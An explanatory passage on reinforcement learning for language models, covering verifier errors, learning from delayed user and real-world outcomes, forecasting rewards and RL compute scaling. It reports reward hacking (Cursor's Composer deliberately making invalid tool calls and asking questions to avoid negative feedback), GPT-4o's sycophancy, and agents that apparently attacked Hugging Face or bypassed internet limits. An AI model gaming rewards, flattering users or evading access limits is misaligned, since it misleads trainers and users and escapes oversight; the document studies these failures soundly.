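A trainer can measure this effect with one more training run that uses the same model, tasks, prompts and number of updates, but replaces each verdict with a random pass or fail at the real verifier's pass rate. Only the gain beyond this control is evidence that the model learned from the verifier's verdicts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that gain is 7.7 of the 29.1 points. Rad and colleagues' run with both error rates at 50% was effectively such a control, and it accounted for only 0.6 of their 8.0 points, so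 most of their improvement depended on correct verdicts.

If the real reward includes a format penalty, the control should keep it, so that the two differ only in the verdicts on correctness. The control should also be run several times if the budget allows, because results without a useful signal can vary widely. For example, Plesner and colleagues' four runs with half the groups reversed had a standard deviation of 0.11. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing a second family of models and using problems published after the model's training data ends.

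### Random errors average out, but consistent ones can be learned

A model can't influence a random error in its reward. Luck in real-world results can act the same way, as the next section discusses. A consistent error depends on something in the answer, so the model can learn to trigger it or avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could always compute the right answer.

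Random errors delayed learning but usually had little effect on the final score. Consistent false negatives had similar results. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common markup for formulas, the model stopped using that markup and then learned normally.

Consistent false positives did lasting damage. One verifier accepted answers that were close to the right number. By about update 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so J was near zero and learning stalled. Another verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

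The two words did different damage because the model used them in different kinds of answers. After "Certainly", it mostly went on to do the sum correctly. To use "python", it wrote a program it couldn't run and made up the result. The reward strengthened that whole pattern, so the model unlearned arithmetic.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In some runs, the model collapsed even though few wrong answers passed at the start. Egashira and colleagues also found that a verifier with errors on both sides of the right answer caused only a plateau, while one with fewer errors, unevenly placed around the right answer, caused a collapse. The outcome depended on how much a trigger improved an answer's reward and how often the model already produced that trigger. In a test where the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

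Judges used in practice have similar weaknesses, besides the leniency about rubrics described earlier. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges approve an answer that is just a colon. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues may have seen a milder case when they replaced their tests with a judge of 4 billion weights. The judge's scores kept rising, but the model's real score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652. With a judge of 30 billion weights, the real score reached 0.871.

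Error rates measured before training can therefore miss the errors that matter most. A trainer needs to measure them again on the model's latest attempts and check passes and failures separately, since a random sample from a hard task contains few right answers. Using a correct verifier for some updates also helps, but it may be needed often. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every ten updates meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required one every two updates, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

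## Learn from outcomes that arrive after the work is done

Tests and judges can only estimate how useful a piece of work will be. The people who asked for it find out by using it, which may take seconds or years. A trainer who waits for that result gets a more direct measure of success, but luck may have affected the result, and the model may have changed by the time it arrives.

### Users who respond within hours

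The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion. It handles over 400 million requests a day, so feedback is plentiful. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: +0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of

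0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

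Cursor now trains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe the cycle:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond. One cycle collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
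3. The training program uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights.
4. The team runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch anything that has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the next cycle starts with data from that version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Its main advantage is that the users are real. A container can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but the programmer is much harder to simulate, because they may change their mind or want something they didn't write down.

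Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or error ranges. The first two measure the kind of behaviour that the reward is likely to draw on, so they aren't an independent check on it.

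Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. In one, the training program discarded any attempt in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. This could happen because, in the policy gradient formula, discarding an attempt has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero. If the other attempts at a hard task mostly get negative advantages, training makes them less likely, and invalid calls become more likely as a result. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

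The other hack was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, but the reward didn't penalize Composer for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made the model stop asking. The team noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

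In both cases, the model escaped negative feedback by avoiding feedback altogether. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is still harder to get away with when training on real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. That holds as long as the reward reflects what the users want.

### Quick approval can mislead

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

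The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. This is OpenAI's early assessment, and it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the ratings, because OpenAI released several changes together.

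The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the release, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and sided with the users. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the flattery because it measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure. Someone who asks whether to leave a steady job for a shaky business may enjoy an enthusiastic answer today and regret following it a year later. By then, few users will go back to rate the answer, and a trainer would struggle to separate its effect from everything else that happened that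 year.

### Forecasts that events will settle

Forecasting offers a late reward that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. For example, a model might estimate the probability that the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. After that day, a program looks up the temperature and scores the forecast.

If f is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, a common reward is −(f − y)². The average of (f − y)² over many questions is the Brier score. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected penalty is

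(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only when the forecast f equals the true chance q. The second part is luck, which no forecaster can remove, so a model gets the highest average reward by reporting q.

It takes many questions for that average to emerge. Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.22. The 60% forecast does worse by 0.07 when the event happens (0.16 against 0.09) and better by 0.13 when it doesn't (0.36 against 0.49). The difference averages only 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.092. Over N questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.092/√N, so it takes about 340 settled questions for the true difference to equal two standard errors.

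For a gap of d between the wrong forecast and the true chance, the number is 16q(1 − q)/d². Halving the gap quadruples it.

| Forecast, when the true chance is 70% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84 |
| 60% | 336 |
| 65% | 1,344 |
| 68% | 8,400 |

This assumes that the questions are independent. The outcomes of a hundred questions about one election are often correlated, so they provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent questions would.

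The luck is a random error in the sense of the previous section, but a common GRPO setting, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, can turn it into a lasting bias. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two attempts, one forecasting 70% and the other 99%. The 99% forecast scores somewhat better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. Its average penalty is 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the 70% forecast, so the raw rewards favour the honest forecast. After the division, however, the better-scoring attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap between them. The 99% forecast scores better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4 and training pushes the model towards certainty.

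*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports such overconfidence. After training with ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%, but some of the model's answers drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The team later added penalties for both.

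### Hide the answer when replaying the past

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on questions whose outcomes were already known, so they didn't have to wait for the events to happen. But if the result is in the model's earlier training data or in the material supplied with the question, the model can get a high reward by repeating it instead of forecasting, which won't help it predict events that haven't happened yet.

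The most obvious source of leaks is pretraining, since a model whose training text runs to 2025 may know who won an election in 2024. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only events settled after the model's knowledge ends. It also restricts the news in the prompt to articles from before the forecast date and discards articles with unclear dates. The researchers in the 2025 project also didn't fully trust the publication dates in their news search, so they had OpenAI's o3 read the headlines for the test questions and removed any question whose headlines revealed something too early.

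Choosing only questions that have already settled can also leak answers. For example, a question opened in January might be whether a minister will resign by December. If researchers collect settled questions in June, they will include this one only if the minister has already resigned. A model could then learn to answer yes to questions of that form. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited their 2025 test set to questions whose original closing date had passed.

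Training on a question twice can leak its answer, because rewards from the first pass reveal the outcome and the model can memorise it. Turtel and colleagues found that repeated passes led to severe overfitting, so they trained their model on each question once, in date order.

### What forecasting models have learned

The 2025 project started with a reasoning model of 14 billion weights and 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, the researchers picked a random forecast date from the period when betting was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. A second round of training added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The test used 1,265 questions whose forecast dates all came after the outcomes of the training questions were known.

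| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

Training and combining forecasts closed about two-fifths of the gap between the starting model and the market. The lead over o1 is less certain because it comes from comparing seven combined forecasts with a single forecast from o1. A version trained on only the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199 without combining forecasts, almost the same as o1.

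*Future-as-Label* trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news articles. A second model used later news to determine what had happened. It had no access to the forecasts, so its mistakes couldn't favour one forecasting style. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the Qwen model had given to the actual result. A 50% forecast scores −0.7 under this rule and a wrong forecast of 99% scores −4.6, so overconfidence is heavily penalised.

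On 293 questions people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A Qwen model seven times larger, without this training, scored 0.211. The starting model was barely better than answering 50% every time, so it had a lot of room to improve. Some of the gain came from better calibration. The average gap between the model's probabilities and how often events happened fell from about 22 percentage points to 10. Both projects come from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates forecasting questions for training, so independent replications would be useful.

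*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on questions about future events instead of past ones, so the answers can't leak to the model before it responds. At 8 p.m. each day, a program gives the model 500 questions that events should settle the next day. The model searches the web and makes four attempts at each question, and the program stores the attempts without a reward. At 8:30 the next evening, the program looks up the results, attaches a reward to each stored attempt and updates the model's weights.

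However, an average of 36% of the questions had no result available at the scheduled time, because a website was slow to report it or the event was postponed or cancelled. The program discards these questions, which leaves about 320 a day. That is close to the number needed to tell a 60% forecast from a 70% one in the example above. Over eight days of training, three models with 3 to 8 billion weights generally became more accurate and better calibrated on the same 500 questions.

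The models could also find betting odds while searching, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look up what other people expected. That helps when a betting market exists but would do little for questions without one. The design also covers only questions that events will settle by the next day. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

### Laboratories and robots

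Physical experiments are even slower, because reactions take time and a robot can fold a shirt only as fast as its arms can move.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots run the experiments. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 designed a batch of reaction mixtures, and the robots mixed and incubated them and measured the results, which GPT-5 used to design the next batch.

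The study ran six rounds of tests in six months, according to ManufacturingTomorrow. OpenAI reports that they covered more than 36,000 mixtures, an average of about 6,000 per round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a cost per gram of protein 40% below the previous best and a 27% higher yield per litre. This is a large gain for six rounds, but the companies ran the study themselves. Some of the improvement may also have come from what GPT-5 read, since it had internet access and a paper describing the best existing method as well as its own earlier results.

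GPT-5 changed its plans between rounds by reading the earlier results, apparently without any change to its weights. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tests how well this works for CRISPR screens, which alter many genes to find the ones that affect a trait. Language models from several families picked better experiments when they could see the results of previous rounds than when the researchers hid them. This kind of learning needs no training run, and a single round can be enough to change the plan. But it lasts only while the results are in the prompt, so a different project starts from the same model as before.

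In *WeightLoop* (2026), a program uses all the measurements so far to correct the weights of a model that predicts experimental results. The corrected model then chooses the next batch.

Robot training usually changes the weights too. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a robot model that practised making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Its training method, RECAP, combines human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from people who step in when it goes wrong. A value function estimates each action's advantage, and the model takes that estimate as an input. On the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

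A round of robot training can be short. In *Value as Memory* (2026), researchers taught a robot to fold a cardboard box, starting with 200 demonstrations and 100 attempts for a first stage of reinforcement learning, then collecting 20 attempts in each further round. At up to two minutes per attempt, a further round needs at most 40 minutes of robot time, plus time to reset the table and update the model. Twenty pass-or-fail results measure a success rate near 50% only to within about 11 percentage points, which is one reason to use a value function as well as the final result.

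### Wait, replay or use an early proxy

When outcomes are slow, a trainer can wait for them, replay old cases, or reward something that shows up sooner. Which of these is possible depends partly on whether the model's own actions affect the outcome.

Replay suits forecasting because the weather in Dallas is the same whatever the model predicts, so one recorded temperature is enough to score any number of forecasts. Sales records are much less useful for training a model to write marketing plans, because they don't show how the model's plan would have done in place of the one the company chose. Waiting for new results only partly helps. If the model writes eight plans and the company carries out one, the other seven never get a result. Ginkgo's laboratory avoided the problem by testing thousands of mixtures side by side, which few companies could do with marketing plans.

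An early proxy can score all eight plans at once. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses one to train a model that proposes AI experiments. Measuring a proposal's true value requires training another model, which is too expensive to do for every attempt. Instead, the researchers give a language model the records of experiments they have run and have it predict the gain from each proposal. They rank repeated proposals below all valid new ones, because a repeat could get a high predicted gain even though they would learn nothing from it.

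*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao et al., 2026) applies the idea to events that may take weeks or months to settle. Its model researches a question in stages. After each stage, it writes down its evidence and current probability, then continues from those notes. A judge that doesn't know the outcome uses a rubric to grade each stage's search, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. A stage normally scores between 0 and 1, but gets −1 for serious faults such as made-up facts.

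The reward did not depend on the outcomes, so the researchers could use them as a separate test. On 229 settled questions from ForecastBench, PPO with these rewards improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151, and GRPO improved it to 0.176. On 126 Polymarket questions, PPO improved the score from 0.162 to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the market. If the forecasts before and after training typically differ by 20 points and the questions are independent, the standard error of the change is roughly 0.012 on the first set and 0.016 on the second. Under these assumptions, the PPO gain on ForecastBench is probably real, but the gain on Polymarket could be due to chance.

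The same rubric did little to improve PPO's results when the model worked without stages and got one grade for the whole attempt. The model's score on ForecastBench went only from 0.198 to 0.197, and its accuracy on the Polymarket questions fell from 70% to 65%.

### Check the proxy against the final outcome

Chai and colleagues prove when a proxy can safely replace the outcome. Each stage's grade has to equal the average final reward that would follow, given everything that has happened so far. Training on the grades then gives the same average update as training on outcomes, with less noise, because luck after that stage no longer affects the reward. If the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, about 80% of attempts with a grade of 0.8 should succeed. A trainer can check this by grading finished cases as they stood at an early stage and comparing the grades with the results.

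Few proxies will match that closely, but higher grades should at least correlate with better results. Chai and colleagues' own evidence casts some doubt on whether they do. In 150 attempts by several models at 30 questions, those with a reasoning error predicted the right outcome about as often as those without one. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes are too noisy to reveal bad reasoning. But the errors they looked for may instead have had little effect on forecasts, and 30 questions are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

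A proxy that is only weakly related to the outcome may still be worth using. Suppose a software company wants edits that need no repair for three months, but rewards those that draw no complaint in the first day. In its old records, 10% of the edits that lasted drew a complaint in the first day, and 60% of those that failed drew none. In the terms of the previous section, the proxy has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 60%, so J is 0.3. If half of all edits last, training needs about eight times as many attempts as it would with the three-month results. A product with many users can easily supply that many attempts, and the feedback arrives about 90 times sooner.

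But as with any verifier, those error rates can change during training, for example if later versions learn to write edits whose faults take more than a day to appear. In OpenAI's case, a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong, but adding the ratings to the reward still seems to have made the model worse. The company in the example therefore needs to repeat the comparison as three-month results come in for newer versions. It could also keep an older version running for some users and check whether a gain in the proxy leads to a gain three months later.

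The check has to include some work that the proxy scored low. If a laboratory tests only the proposals with the highest predicted gains, it will learn which of them fall short, but not which rejected proposals would have worked. Testing a few rejected proposals at random would reveal some of those.

### Why old attempts harm training

The model may keep changing while a trainer waits for results. The policy gradient formula averages over on-policy data, meaning attempts by the model being updated. Jain explains that after each update, Cursor has only attempts by the previous version. The company has to release the new version to get fresh ones, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

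Training on old attempts risks overshooting. Suppose a coding model asks clarifying questions on 5% of tasks, while users would be happiest with 10%. Attempts by this version correctly show that asking more often would help. If feedback takes a month and the trainer updates the model every day with month-old attempts, the rate may reach 10% and keep rising for another month before the trainer receives any attempts by a version that asks too often. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimization as a reason for releasing Composer so often.

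A training program can compensate for changes in the model by weighting each old attempt by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. This works on average, but the weights soon become extreme. For a 1,000-token attempt, the weight is about 21,000 if the current model makes every token 1% more likely, and about 0.00004 if it makes every token 1% less likely. A few attempts can then determine the whole update. GRPO limits the problem by capping the probability change for each token separately, and the 2025 forecasting project set this cap at 20%. The result is stable but only approximately correct, and it gets less accurate as the attempts get older.

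Even a one-day delay can make data slightly stale. In *FutureWorld*, the model starts on the next batch of questions half an hour before the previous day's results come in. The version that answers each batch may therefore be one daily update behind.

Stopping all updates until the results arrive keeps the data fresh but means fewer updates. RECAP instead makes older data usable. The robot model learns what good and bad actions look like and is then told to produce good ones, so it can learn from people's demonstrations and its own clumsy early attempts as well as from recent ones. *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a later robot model, π0.7, that takes further information about each recorded attempt as input, so that lower-quality data improves the model instead of degrading it. But old recordings don't include the results of actions nobody had tried yet, so the robot still needs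 new attempts to find out whether a new technique works.

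## Estimate what more reinforcement learning compute buys

More computing power allows more and longer attempts when a program can check results within minutes, but it can't make a customer or a chemical reaction respond sooner. AI companies have spent heavily on both the number and the length of attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the compute used for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

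Toby Ord, whose count of bits per token appeared earlier, estimated how much improvement this spending buys. He concluded in October 2025 that the returns were poor and that the cheap increases were nearly over.

### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME problems. One shows accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with inference compute, which the trained model uses to answer, mostly by reasoning for longer. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, and the points on both lie close to a straight line.

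In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), Ord compares how accuracy rises with inference compute and with reinforcement learning compute. A hundred times more inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, a little over half as much. Ord rounds this to half, so a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 100², or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning compute. The unrounded percentages give about 4,000, so the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude. A later OpenAI chart is roughly consistent with it, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3.

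Even at that exchange rate, reinforcement learning can be a bargain, because a company pays for it once, while longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model. What matters is how large reinforcement learning already is in the training bill. Taking pretraining as 1:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total bill | Total after ten times more reinforcement learning | Increase in the total |
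|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The second row corresponds to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ord reads a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 as showing that the model had already reached the fourth row, and he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended. After that, companies would have to get most further gains by letting models reason for longer, which costs more per use.

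Once reinforcement learning uses most of the training compute, its share of compute can't rise much further, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that training compute grows about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 22 months, and on the o1 chart it would add about 16 points of accuracy.

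Ord also combines rough exchange rates between kinds of compute, and concludes that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Starting from the fourth row, that increase would multiply the total training cost by about 500,000.

He links these poor returns to the small number of bits in each verdict. That explains why reinforcement learning needs so much compute, but not why its line is flatter. If every bit took 10,000 times as much compute, the whole line would shift right by four powers of ten and keep its slope. The slope falls only if the compute needed per bit rises with each gain, which could happen as models move on to longer tasks.

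### Thin data and falling prices

The research organisation Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning productive, but disputes both the 10,000 figure and the idea that the cost of inference will stay high.

The 10,000 figure comes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. It also applies to the methods OpenAI used for its first reasoning models, when reinforcement learning was such a small part of the cost that the company had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues' training method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as ordinary GRPO. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold steps, which would turn 10,000 into 100. But those experiments used far less compute than o1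 or o3, so they show how much the method can matter but can't be used to set the figure for current models.

Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI adds that progress may be slower in practice than on benchmarks, because small models that imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

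Cheaper inference should also make training cheaper, since most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts. Training costs probably fall by less than a factor of 5 to 10, because part of the fall in inference prices comes from replacing a large model with a small one, and a company training its best model can't do that.

### What controlled experiments have found

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training, but several groups have measured returns on smaller models. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. They trained mainly on maths problems and tested the models on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

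R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. In another set of runs, B was about 2 for the final recipe, which means the model makes a fifth of its possible gain by half of M and four-fifths by twice M. That fourfold increase in compute therefore yields three-fifths of the possible gain, while a further tenfold increase adds only the last fifth.

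OpenAI's charts show a different pattern, with accuracy still rising in a nearly straight line over four tenfold increases in compute. One possible reason is that Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 53,000 or so problems, while a company can keep raising the ceiling by adding new tasks.

Other choices also moved the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs differed by only about two points. Allowing longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-weight model with one-sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. That comparison leaves out the extra compute used to pretrain the larger model, but it suggests that a company that has reached a ceiling should change something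 else before adding more of the same training.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. They pretrained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, giving a reward only if every move was right. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a fixed amount to the pass rate, and that amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. Models with better pretraining also reached a higher final pass rate. A small test on maths with a 1-billion-weight language model found the same pattern.

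Ord's cost table holds pretraining fixed, but Shen and colleagues' results suggest that a company would expand it along with reinforcement learning. They estimate that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% to 28% across the model sizes they tested. If something similar holds for the largest models, a company would get more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning than Ord's fixed slope implies, because pretraining would grow too. The models Shen and colleagues compared had at most about a thousandth of the weights that Ord assumed for GPT-4, so this is a long extrapolation.

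For the larger chess models, extra reinforcement learning raised the pass rate for a single attempt (pass@1) but barely changed pass@16. On hard puzzles, it made the models more likely to choose some correct moves they had hardly ever chosen before, but also some wrong ones. Meta reports that for Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, both pass@1 and pass@16 rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps. However, Meta measured this on the training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model improved on new ones.

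Two studies from October 2026 tested how far ahead such curves can predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 updates of a model with 14 billion weights, then trained it for 150 more. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while a version also trained on programming problems levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning than for maths. The extra updates only doubled the compute, so even the maths result is little evidence of what a further tenfold increase would do.

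Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, predicted much further ahead in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, but for small networks that learned two video games from scratch. The average game score didn't rise smoothly enough to extrapolate, so they compared networks level by level, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 240 points in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend held up to 100 times more compute. On the usual Elo scale, a network trained with ten times as much compute as another would beat it on nearly 80% of levels.

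Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in every environment. In the harder game, the best model size did not increase steadily with compute. They connect this to ray interference, the tendency of training to favour tasks that already produce rewards.

Ord was therefore right about the general shape. Over a limited range, reinforcement learning gives a roughly constant gain each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, and the gain eventually shrinks. But the size of the gain depends on the method, the tasks and the base model, all of which have changed since o1, so his figure of 10,000 is best read as an estimate for one company's early methods.

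### Progress since the forecast

Neither of the two main measures of AI progress showed a slowdown in the year after Ord's essay. One is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Between those two models, the time horizon doubled about every three and a half months, close to the 89 days that METR calculated for the period since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months.

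Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizons from the first months of 2026 are therefore evidence against an immediate slowdown, but not evidence about what happened later in the year.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, covers the later months. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated the trend since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. A September 2026 update puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024.

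These figures count against the idea that AI progress as a whole would soon slow down. They don't show whether reinforcement learning scales as poorly as Ord estimated, because over the same period companies also improved pretraining, let models reason for longer, gave them better tools and built better training tasks. Companies rarely publish how much compute goes to each stage.

These causes are hard to separate statistically because they all improve with time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* notes that task length follows a model's release date more closely than its training compute. Part of the reason is that the data include only the leading models of their time. The contribution of better algorithms is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how much they reduce the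 compute needed for a given capability, and these range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Training compute itself grows 3.5 times a year, so the combined effect is equivalent to about 4 times more compute a year at the low estimate and about 1,000 times more at the high one. Without a narrower range, an observer can't tell how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning.

A company could show how much additional reinforcement learning compute improves a model by publishing results from several points in one run, on new tasks and with the same limit on answer length. The base model and the inference compute would then be the same at every point.

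The trends for late 2026 will be even harder to interpret, because safety problems also interrupted training. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. It then paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

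In late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). If the next scores are low, these pauses may be part of the reason, so a slowdown wouldn't by itself show that Ord was right.

### Why longer tasks haven't slowed progress

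In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of Patel and AJ) doubted that training on checkable results would lead to a system that learns as people do. A few months later, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he offered a prize for explaining why progress had stayed fast despite two reasons to expect a slowdown. As tasks get longer, a model may have to do days of work before its result is judged, so each unit of compute yields less feedback. Companies also couldn't immediately repeat the huge increases in compute that had produced o1 and o3.

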